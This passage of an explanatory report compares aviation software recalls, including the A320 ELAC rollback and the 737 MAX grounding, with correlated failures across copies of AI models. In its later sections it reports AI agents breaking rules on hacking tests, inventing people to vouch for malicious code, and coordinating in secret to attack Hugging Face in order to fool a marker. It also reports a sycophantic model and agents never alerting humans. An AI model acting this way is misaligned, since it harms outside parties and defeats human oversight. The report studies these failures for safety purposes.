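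A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the fault itself could improve the results. The A/B test measured approval, including how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people often approve of a model that agrees with them. The update had also added the same kind of feedback as a reward in training. OpenAI believes this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

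The release reached everyone within two days, and OpenAI took another two days to recognise the problem. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A rollback could not undo the advice users had already received. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a user who said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

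OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an earlier trial in which volunteers comment directly on the model. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B results were good.

### Withdrawals and reversals in 2026

In March and April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made three changes to its programming tool Claude Code that it later had to reverse or fix. The changes affected the software and instructions around the models but not the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one change meant to cut computing costs by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the tool delete earlier reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its previous actions.

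The fault got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic released the faulty change on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April.

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in quality. Anthropic at first found it hard to tell the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback, just as a few extra crashes would be hard to notice among 100 ordinary ones. Releasing one change at a time, and comparing users who have it with users who don't, makes the cause easier to find.

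Another of the three was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader testing later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. The company now plans to use gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make the models less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

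A developer can withdraw a model from all users within hours if it runs the model on servers it controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. *Grounded*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and that by 9:59 pm requests to the model were returning errors that directed users to an older one. Access resumed on 1 July. Anthropic withdrew the model because of a legal order rather than a fault found during a staged release, but users could still switch to the older models that were running.

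Anthropic had used a form of staged access before this. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a select group and later released Fable to the general public, with the same underlying capabilities and more safety filters. The early users could reveal problems with the underlying model, but their experience gave little evidence about the added filters or what the general public would ask for.

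OpenAI stopped another model before it reached the public. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse at reporting its actions honestly and at asking the user's permission before going ahead with tasks.

The company made a different decision about GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT. An update of 29 October 2026 made its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures in OpenAI's own tests, although fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of difficult health questions also fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI released the update anyway. It may have judged the change in tone to be worth the extra errors, but testing can prevent a harmful release only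 if the developer will act on a bad result. Setting limits for acceptable results before testing makes it harder to excuse a bad one.

### When waiting is more dangerous

A slow release leaves known faults and security holes in service for longer. CrowdStrike designed its content files for quick release because attackers keep changing their methods. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that a sensor with its updates paused keeps working but becomes less effective over time.

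The best length for a trial depends on how much harm the old version does each day. Suppose an update closes a security hole through which attackers break into 1 in 100,000 computers a day, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the update will crash every computer that receives it. With a million computers, the expected losses are:

immediate release: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 crashes

one-day trial on 1 per cent: about 10 break-ins + 10 crashes.

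The trial is clearly worthwhile if the fault appears within a day. But if attackers break into 1 in 1,000 computers a day, waiting a day allows about 1,000 break-ins, so the trial has no advantage if a break-in is as harmful as a crash. A one-hour trial would result in only about 42 break-ins and 10 crashes. Urgent updates should therefore have a shorter trial, and very rarely be released without one, because an hour is enough to catch a fault that appears immediately.

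A developer can safely run a longer trial if a temporary measure keeps the known fault from doing harm. Regular shutdowns of the 787 did this while Boeing wrote the new generator-control software and airlines installed it.

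## Contain a fault that is already in the whole fleet

When a whole fleet in service already has a fault, an authority can ground every aircraft, restrict how airlines use them, or accept some risk until a fix is ready. In the A320 recall, the European and US authorities chose among these options 29 days after a single upset in which nobody died.

### From one upset to a worldwide order

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reprints findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated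 by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short note by the French accident investigators, adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

The elevator-aileron computer, or ELAC, turns commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators and ailerons, which control pitch and roll. It also limits commands that would pitch the aircraft too far or overload its structure. If one of the two ELACs fails, the other takes over, with the spoiler-elevator computers as a further backup. These backups did not prevent the upset. JetBlue told the FAA that the second ELAC was faulty, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The BEA thinks the upset probably happened during a switchover between ELACs, but it has not said whether the switchover caused the nose to drop or helped to end the drop.

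The aircraft was 20 years old and had flown nearly 77,000 hours, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). Only the hours it had flown since its latest ELAC update were evidence about version L104.

Airbus looked for the cause on a test simulator connected to real flight computers and hydraulic parts. *Single Event Upset*, an account by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, reports that the engineers ruled out every scenario they considered except a single-event upset. That conclusion could be wrong if they missed a scenario. A flipped bit usually leaves no physical trace, and it disappears when the program overwrites the value or the computer restarts, so nobody may ever prove that a particle struck flight 1230. Airbus could justify a recall without that proof because it had found a weakness in L104 through which corrupted data could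 move the elevator, and every aircraft with that version had the same weakness.

Airbus sent its alert to airlines on the evening of Friday 28 November. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) warned that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. It told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The European and US authorities made this compulsory the same day. They allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

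A mechanic first reads the part numbers of both ELACs to see whether they contain L104. The next steps depend on the equipment:

- If the aircraft and its ELACs can accept new software directly, the mechanic cuts the power to one ELAC, loads L103+ into the other and checks its new part number. The mechanic then does the same for the other ELAC.
- If they can't, the mechanic removes both ELACs and installs two that already contain L103+.

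Airbus estimated that the change would take three working hours per aircraft. Three days later, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed it.

The disruption varied widely between airlines. According to ch-aviation, the Indian airline IndiGo had fixed nearly all of its 200 or so affected aircraft by the morning of 29 November and cancelled no flights. Avianca, in Colombia, expected ten days of disruption and stopped selling tickets until 8 December. Turkish Airlines had to fix only eight of its 177 Airbus narrowbodies.

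Part of the difficulty was working out which aircraft had the fault. American Airlines first counted about 340, but cut this to 209 after Airbus clarified its instructions. Airbus revised the alert twice by the end of 29 November. Its list covered all newer-engine models with L104, but it included older models with L104 only if they had upturned wingtips or an enhanced function that reduces the load on the wings. Airbus did not explain in the alert why it left out the others. A manufacturer that keeps accurate records of every aircraft's configuration can help airlines avoid grounding aircraft unnecessarily.

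The work was quick because the earlier version still existed, had a service record and ran on the same computers. By contrast, Boeing issued instructions for installing corrected software about eight months after it warned airlines about the 787's generator fault.

Returning to L103+ also removed whatever L104 had added. In its alert, Airbus describes L104 as supporting "Safety Beyond Standard step 1", so the update was apparently part of a programme to improve safety. The pilots' manuals had to match the older software.

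EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* replaced the emergency order in July 2026. It still bans L104 in the affected configurations but lets airlines install L103+ or other approved ELACs, including later versions. A future version could therefore restore the lost functions without the fault. The directive also gives airlines seven days to amend the flight manuals of affected aircraft.

### What is known about the cause

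EASA attributes the susceptibility to a software update. Airbus says it affects only one type of ELAC hardware, the ELAC B, when it runs L104. Earlier ELAC B software and all software for another type, the ELAC E, are unaffected. Airlines therefore know which computers to change, but the cause of the October upset is less certain. When Daniels wrote about the incident in May 2026, the US investigation was still open. EASA's July directive still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

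On 28 November, Airbus (2025) publicly warned that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". But Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) reports that scientists at the University of Surrey found that radiation at the aircraft's altitude had been normal on 30 October, and called the solar explanation "somewhat puzzling". SIDC also found no burst of solar protons that day, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely.

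The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Airbus was describing what could trigger the fault rather than what had happened on flight 1230. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, and airliners have much less atmosphere above them to absorb the resulting particles. According to Science in School's *What does particle physics have to do with aviation safety?*, the flow of neutrons at 12 kilometres is about 300 times that at sea level.

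The source of the particle matters when an authority chooses a stopgap. If only solar storms could trigger the fault, airlines might keep flying with L104 and avoid high altitudes and polar routes during storms. If an ordinary cosmic ray can trigger it, avoiding those routes and altitudes only during storms would not protect aircraft on a normal day.

A major radiation storm reached the fleet on 11 November, after the JetBlue upset in October but before the recall. SIDC reports that radiation at typical cruising altitudes rose to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years. SIDC does not connect the storm with the JetBlue upset 12 days earlier, and does not think it prompted the recall.

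The authorities' directives mention only the October upset, but coming through the storm is weak evidence that L104 was safe. Suppose that radiation was ten times its normal level on every route for three hours. The fleet would have met as many particles as in:

10 × 3 = 30 ordinary hours.

The fleet had already been through 12 ordinary days, or 288 hours, since flight 1230, so the storm added only about a tenth as much exposure as those days had.

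### How software can make a particle strike worse

Software cannot stop a particle from flipping a bit, but it can determine whether the flipped bit does harm. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, found it hard to see how new software could make a computer more susceptible to flipped bits, except by removing code that had protected it. He wrote that specialists were astonished that the developers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

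Daniels suspects instead that L104 introduced new functions whose results the other channels did not check, and that the software did not protect the data well enough. He says this is a guess. The label "Safety Beyond Standard" fits the idea that L104 added functions, but does not show how Airbus or its suppliers protected them. It is also unclear who wrote the code. Thales makes the ELAC, but Ladkin cites a Reuters report in which Thales said it was not responsible for the software for the function concerned.

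Aircraft makers rarely use chips hardened against radiation, because these are larger, heavier and slower, and need more power. They mostly rely on backup computers and error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each value so that the hardware can find and repair a flipped bit. This memory does not protect the processor's registers and cache, which hold values while the program uses them.

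Programmers can add other protection. When Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, his team kept three copies of every critical value and reversed all the bits in one of them. For the value 0101, the computer would store:

0101, 0101 and 1010.

If a particle changes the first copy to 0111, the other two still represent the same value, so the program can repair the first. The reversed copy also helps if a fault sets all the memory to zero. If all three copies were ordinary, they would match at 0000 and the program would miss the error. With one copy reversed, the program reads that copy as 1111 and detects the mismatch.

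Programs can also repeat a calculation, reject a sudden jump in an input, or regularly check a block of memory against a stored checksum. Each of these checks takes computing time, and a programmer who adds a new variable has to remember to protect it.

Daniels's team also had the computer count the corrupted values it found and keep the count after a shutdown. If the program has repaired 1,000 corrupted values without a failure, the record shows that the protection works, whereas without a count, a lack of failures may only mean that no particle has yet struck an unprotected value. The University of Surrey estimated that memory in aircraft could suffer about 60 errors an hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November storm. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours, so a large fleet could collect useful data quickly.

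### Choosing a stopgap

A stopgap has to suit whatever triggers the fault. Restarting the ELACs would clear a bit that had already flipped, but another particle could flip one a minute later. Keeping passengers strapped in would probably have prevented many of the injuries on flight 1230, but not the structural damage that Airbus feared. Once the authorities had decided that L104 was unsafe, they could either return to L103+ or ground the aircraft. They combined the two, grounding each aircraft until it had the older software.

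The table compares four stopgaps that authorities have used.

| Stopgap | Speed | Cost | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reboot (787, A350) | Days or weeks, with no new software | About an hour for each 787 shutdown | Repeat it on time until the permanent fix |
| Operating limit (737 runways) | As soon as crews know about it | Restricted routes or diversions | Remember it on every relevant flight |
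| Rollback (A320) | Three days for more than 98 per cent of the fleet | About three working hours per aircraft, some cancelled flights and the loss of new functions | Do it correctly once and keep the faulty version off the aircraft |
| Grounding (737 MAX after its second crash) | Hours | All the aircraft's flights, for 20 months in the United States | Stop flying |

A reboot is cheap, but airlines have to keep doing it. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft each need a reboot every week and staff miss one in 1,000. They will miss:

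1,000 × 52 × 0.001 = 52 reboots a year.

If the fault appears soon after one week without a reboot, each missed reboot could cause a failure. If it appears after a little more than two weeks, staff would have to miss two in a row. If these mistakes are independent, that would happen only about once in 20 years across the whole fleet. But if a planner deletes the task from a maintenance schedule, staff will miss every later reboot, possibly on many aircraft, which gives the stopgap a common-mode fault of its own. A longer margin gives the airline more time to notice the mistake, but somebody still has to check that the reboots are happening.

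Operating limits depend even more on people, because the crew must apply them while doing other work. The 737 limit was fairly easy to follow because it listed the seven runways it covered. A limit on flying through "high radiation" would need a threshold, a reliable forecast and a way to warn aircraft already in the air.

A rollback needs less continuing attention. A mechanic can confirm the installed version from its part number, and the authority can ban reinstalling the faulty one. But a rollback is useless if the fault was there from the start, as it was in the A330 software that made Qantas flight 72 pitch down. It can also be dangerous if the previous version has a worse fault, such as one the update corrected.

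Grounding works even if nobody understands the fault, but the disruption it causes depends mainly on how long the permanent fix will take. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft covered in the United States needed the A320 change, at a labour cost of $255 each. The total of about $140,000 leaves out replacement computers, for which the FAA had no figures, and cancelled flights. Even so, a strict order was much easier to accept when the repair took three hours than it would have been if the repair had kept aircraft on the ground for months.

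### How the FAA estimates fleet risk

When a fix takes months, the authority has to judge how much risk the fleet can carry in the meantime. The FAA uses a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In its simplest form, analysts estimate the number of future crashes by multiplying:

number of aircraft × hours each will fly × failures per hour × share of failures that end in a crash.

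They can then multiply the result by the proportion of people aboard who would probably die. They calculate this for the fleet's remaining life, assuming nobody fixes the fault, and again for the period before every aircraft has the fix. They also estimate the risk per flight hour, because a small fleet can have a low total even if each flight is very dangerous.

The estimates for the fleet's life and for the period before the fix can give very different impressions. Suppose that a new type of aircraft has a fault expected to cause one crash in 25 million flight hours. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the manufacturer goes on to build thousands of aircraft, the fleet might fly 250 million hours over its life, which gives an estimate of ten crashes. But if only 300 aircraft are in service and new software will take six months, they may fly just 450,000 hours before the fix:

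450,000 ÷ 25,000,000 = 0.018 crashes.

That is a probability of about 1.8 per cent. An authority could reasonably decide that the fault must be corrected but still hesitate to ground the fleet.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimated crash rate. Suppose the type has already crashed once in its first 500,000 hours. If the true rate were one in 25 million hours, there would have been only a 2 per cent chance of a crash so early. Some early crashes are bad luck, and analysts examine mainly the fleets that have had one. But a rate closer to one in 500,000 hours would explain the crash much better, and would give:

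450,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.9 crashes before the fix,

or a 59 per cent chance of at least one. A single crash is too little evidence to choose between these rates. With 95 per cent confidence the upper bound is 4.74 ÷ 500,000 per hour, which would mean more than four crashes before the fix. The lower estimate therefore needs strong engineering evidence, such as data on how often a sensor fails and tests of how crews react.

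### Why the 737 MAX kept flying

The FAA faced this kind of decision after the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018. It used its method to predict further fatal accidents over the fleet's life if the flight-control software went uncorrected, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

In November, the FAA had ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If the software repeatedly trimmed the nose down, pilots were to switch off the electric trim and trim by hand. The FAA and Boeing believed that crews who followed these instructions could control the aircraft, and they expected new software within months. They therefore judged the risk acceptable until then.

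In the invented example, instructions that saved nine aircraft out of ten would reduce the expected number of crashes from 0.9 to 0.09, and the probability of at least one crash would be about 9 per cent. If they saved only half, that probability would be 36 per cent. The pilots' response can therefore matter as much as the software's failure rate. It is hard to measure in advance because pilots in a simulator may know that a fault is coming, while a crew in service has to recognise it among several alarms.

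A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Its crew switched off the electric trim, as the instructions required, but did not regain control. Every crew had received those instructions, so a misjudgement about how well they would work affected the whole fleet, just as the software fault did. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the crash.

The authorities acted much more strictly over the A320, although flight 1230 had lost only 100 feet. They may have learned from the 737 MAX, but they also had an easier choice because Airbus could supply a version of the ELAC software without the fault, whereas every version of the 737 MAX in service had the dangerous function. An authority that approves an update should therefore check that the old version will remain available and that airlines can reinstall it quickly.

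The FAA's method estimates only an average number of accidents, so it should also be used carefully when one event could trigger a fault in many aircraft at once. If a single storm could cause all of those accidents, grounding the fleet may be justified even when the average looks tolerable.

### The benefit of identical software

A shared fault is easier to remove than many different ones. One in-flight upset that caused 22 minor injuries led Airbus to find a weakness in thousands of aircraft. Mechanics around the world could then follow the same instructions, and they also corrected aircraft that had never shown a problem.

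The advantage can be large when failures occur separately. Suppose 6,000 identical aircraft share a fault that randomly causes an average of one failure a year across the fleet. Engineers will find the fault after a year on average, and if they correct it at once, it will have caused a single failure.

Now suppose that the fleet uses six different programs, each on 1,000 aircraft and each with its own fault. The fleet still has one failure a year at first, but engineers need six failures to find all the faults. The average wait for a failure in any particular program is six years, and the average wait until the last of the six faults appears is:

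6 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + ⅙) = 14.7 years.

On the other hand, if the six faults had different triggers, a single trigger such as a date could disable only 1,000 aircraft at once instead of 6,000. Identical software therefore helps when the first failure is mild and happens alone, but is dangerous when the first failure reaches the whole fleet.

Someone also has to recognise that the failure came from the design. JetBlue reported that the second ELAC was faulty, and replacing a faulty unit is a normal repair. If the investigation had ended there, one aircraft would have had a new computer and the rest of the fleet would have kept flying with L104.

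## Establish how far copies of one AI model fail together

Copies of one AI model share every weakness in their weights, but two copies can still answer the same question differently. A language model writes text in small pieces, calculating a probability for every candidate for the next piece. The software that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early on can lead to a completely different answer.

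Instances can therefore share a failure propensity, q(x), and still have different outcomes. If q(x) is 0.2, about 20 instances in 100 fail. If the developer switched off the random choice, so that the software always picked the most probable piece, instances with identical text would nearly always give the same answer, and q(x) would be close to 0 or 1, as it is for a timer fault.

### What instances share

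| Part of the system | Which instances usually have it in common |
|---|---|
| Weights | All instances of one version of the model |
| System instructions and tools | All instances in one product or test |
| Serving infrastructure (servers, networks, shared storage) | Instances that run in the same place |
| Input and conversation history | None, unless several receive the same task or read the same document |
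| Random sampling | None |

The system instructions can matter as much as the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, which are instances that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The agents had only light, generic instructions, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise outside systems during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but even a much smaller effect would mean that a failure rate measured in one configuration doesn't apply to another with the same weights. A model's good record in a product also gives little assurance about how it will behave when research staff run it without the product's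 instructions and software.

Copies of an AI model can fail at the same time because many of them encounter the same condition, because something they all depend on breaks, or because they influence one another. Each cause needs a different remedy, so an approver has to find out which one applies.

### One condition, different outcomes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. Agents had to break into one of two simulated networks. AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations without being told to. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for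 it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21 per cent | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3 per cent | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8 per cent | 19 |

(AISI doesn't state the nine runs for Mythos 5, but they are what remains after the single GPT-5.6 Sol run.)

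Mythos 5 ran 43 times with the same weights and much the same task, and AISI found unsanctioned action in nine of those runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably be between about 11 and 35 per cent.

However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. A single agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort, so the number of affected runs is a better measure than the number of actions.

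The condition also differed slightly between runs. In some, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, but agents also broke them in some runs where they had everything they needed. The 21 per cent is therefore an average over several conditions, and q(x) may have been much higher in some of them.

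The clean records of the other five models are weak evidence that any one of them fails less often than Mythos 5. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly among the five, each model had about nine. A model with the same failure rate as Mythos 5 would have a 12 per cent chance of completing nine independent runs without an incident.

A second instance has some value as a backup when q(x) is well below 1. If two instances each fail 21 per cent of the time and only random sampling separates them, both fail in:

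0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4 per cent of cases.

But a backup is useful only when the system can discard the bad result. When a single harmful act is enough to do damage, every extra instance adds risk. If ten such instances work separately on the same task, the probability that at least one takes harmful action is:

1 − 0.79¹⁰ = about 90 per cent.

### Conditions that reach many instances

The test that led to the Hugging Face incident, called ExploitGym, asks a model to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Some were probably impossible. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board came from this group. Per task, that makes an unsolved one about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

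(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47.

An impossible task therefore worked much like a trigger in aircraft software, affecting the agents that received it but not most of the others. Part of the difference may come from running time, because an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps looking if it can't. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Some were allowed far more than its public products allow. As with the 787's counter, short runs would have given little evidence about what happened in long ones.

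An attacker can also create a condition on purpose by writing text that manipulates a model. Because q(x) is the same for every instance with the same instructions, the attacker can try many texts on one instance and then use the best one on all the others. A text that works only 5 per cent of the time would succeed about 500 times if 10,000 instances read it. Differences in instructions, tools and earlier conversation change the success rate, so a text that works in one product may fail in another. But these differences don't make the products separate designs, so a developer who blocks a text after it first succeeds in one product should check all the others that use the same weights.

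### Shared infrastructure

Instances also fail together when the systems that run them break, even if nothing is wrong with the weights. In September 2025, Anthropic described serving faults that had degraded Claude's answers. A serving fault affects whichever requests pass through the faulty machines or software. It can therefore affect only some instances of one model, along with instances of other models, so a backup from another model family gives no protection if it runs on the same servers.

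The agents in OpenAI's tests all got software packages from one internal storage system. On 4 July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI took the system offline the next day and paused some tests while it investigated. No test of a single agent would have revealed that the agents could overload the system together.

The cause of a sudden stop on 12 July is less certain. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running at about 01:30 that morning. Those that stopped came from two batches with different start times, so the investigators think an outside process ended them. All 11 of the agents that had done most to coordinate the attack were gone by early that day. Anyone who saw only the fall in activity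 might have thought that the agents had given up or that a safeguard had worked.

Sometimes the shared resource is human attention. Imagine 1,000 driverless taxis that each ask a remote operator for help once every ten hours, for a total of 100 requests an hour. Ten operators who spend two minutes on each request can handle 300 an hour. If a power cut knocks out the city's traffic lights and every taxi asks for help once every ten minutes, the operators receive 6,000 requests an hour, 20 times as many as they can answer. Most of the taxis wait in the road. Each taxi is working as its designers intended, and a trial with one taxi at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem.

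### When instances influence one another

The formula for double failures assumes that copies fail independently once the shared conditions are fixed. That assumption fails if the copies can communicate, because one copy's discovery changes what the others do.

Suppose an instance working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a harmful shortcut. If the instances are isolated, 1 in 1,000 use it on average, however many are running. Now suppose they can exchange messages, and 90 per cent of the others adopt the shortcut once any instance finds it.

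| Instances in contact | Chance that at least one finds the shortcut | Average share that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 100 | 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 10,000 | Almost 100 per cent | 90 per cent |

The weights and the task are the same in every row. A trial with ten instances would usually find nothing wrong with a system in which 9,000 of 10,000 instances later misbehave. A staged release that starts with a small group has the same weakness if the risk depends on how many instances are in contact.

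### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They spent six days at the company with access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

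OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and meant to keep them isolated. Some found they could leave messages in the shared storage system. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The share of agents that took part in the attack depends on which agents are counted. Of those that used the board, 58 per cent took part. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5 per cent of the total did, but most of the others apparently never found the board, so the low figure doesn't mean that they declined. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, Wijk and colleagues put the share at over 90 per cent, although some may have taken part only briefly.

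Nearly all the agents were trying to pass their own tasks. They had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated marker would read their transcripts and reject such answers. Much of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to learn how to fool this marker. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using such a marker, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

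So hundreds of agents in constant contact shared one mistaken belief for days, though they did correct other mistakes. When one agent blamed a series of unexplained restarts on a lack of memory, others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support. The difference may be that they could observe the restarts but not how OpenAI would mark their work. When none of the copies can check a claim, their agreement is poor evidence that it is true.

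### How much was propensity and how much communication

OpenAI unintentionally tested where the message board came from. Agents had used an earlier board in the same storage system, but on 6 July the company replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It had also closed some of the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were again leaving each other messages. A few hours later, an agent that did not know about this new board started another, which became the main one. The agents could not have got the idea from the deleted messages, so the tendency must have come from the weights, or from the weights and the task together.

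The models probably learned to communicate without authorisation during training. OpenAI trains them to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to settings without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared systems, other agents found them, and training reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run for the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Through training, copies that communicated in the spring may have influenced copies that never read their messages.

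More than one model shows this tendency. GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board, and agents in AISI's tests tried to reach other agents too. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which an agent leaves a fake notice for the next AI agent, claiming that the malicious code change already had approval.

Communication between the agents is the better explanation for how the attack spread. Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part. That share rose to over 90 per cent the same day, after one agent posted a method that worked and another confirmed it. Isolated agents would each have had to discover the method separately, and so many were very unlikely to do so within hours.

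Some agents also directed others. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through another agent. Agents in the group also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information. One agent tried to put off such an experiment, but went ahead after another urged it to keep its promise.

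Agents could also restrain one another, though this was rare. One agent that was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent, then dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The investigators found one agent that refused to join the attack. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but continued, including one that wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

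That remark mentions both the agent's situation and its peers, and the two are hard to separate. A message on the board becomes part of the situation of many copies, and copies with the same weights are likely to respond to it in similar ways. The investigators noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. They suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Identical weights may therefore have helped the agents communicate.

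Wijk and colleagues also looked at the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the marker or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

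This suggests that most agents joined for their own purposes rather than because others asked them to. Those purposes could still have come from other agents, though, because the belief that there was a marker to fool had also spread through the board.

The classification is also uncertain, because the investigators had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and did not have time to check the labels carefully. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were instances of that same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

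The two reports establish that the agents communicated on a large scale, that discoveries passed from one agent to hundreds of others, and that nearly every agent present joined in. They do not show how many would have attacked Hugging Face if each had worked alone. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks with the same allowances but no means of communication, and compare the results. Neither report describes such a comparison, and it would be difficult to run now because OpenAI has encrypted the internal model and closed it to its own researchers.

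### Why more copies did not mean more oversight

Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts of all 1,200 agents on the message board for attempts to alert a human. They found none, though between three and six agents considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

If the 1,300 or so transcripts were independent observations, the chance that an agent reports such an incident would be below about 1 in 400 by the 3/T rule. They were far from independent, so agents could be more likely to report in other circumstances. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on instances of a model to watch one another. Human employees differ in background and temperament, which makes it more likely that one of them will object. Identical copies lack those differences, and random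 sampling only partly makes up for them.

A developer can try to make agents more likely to report problems by giving them an obvious way to do so and training them to use it. The improvement would reach every copy at once, as the weakness did.

### Where the aircraft comparison holds

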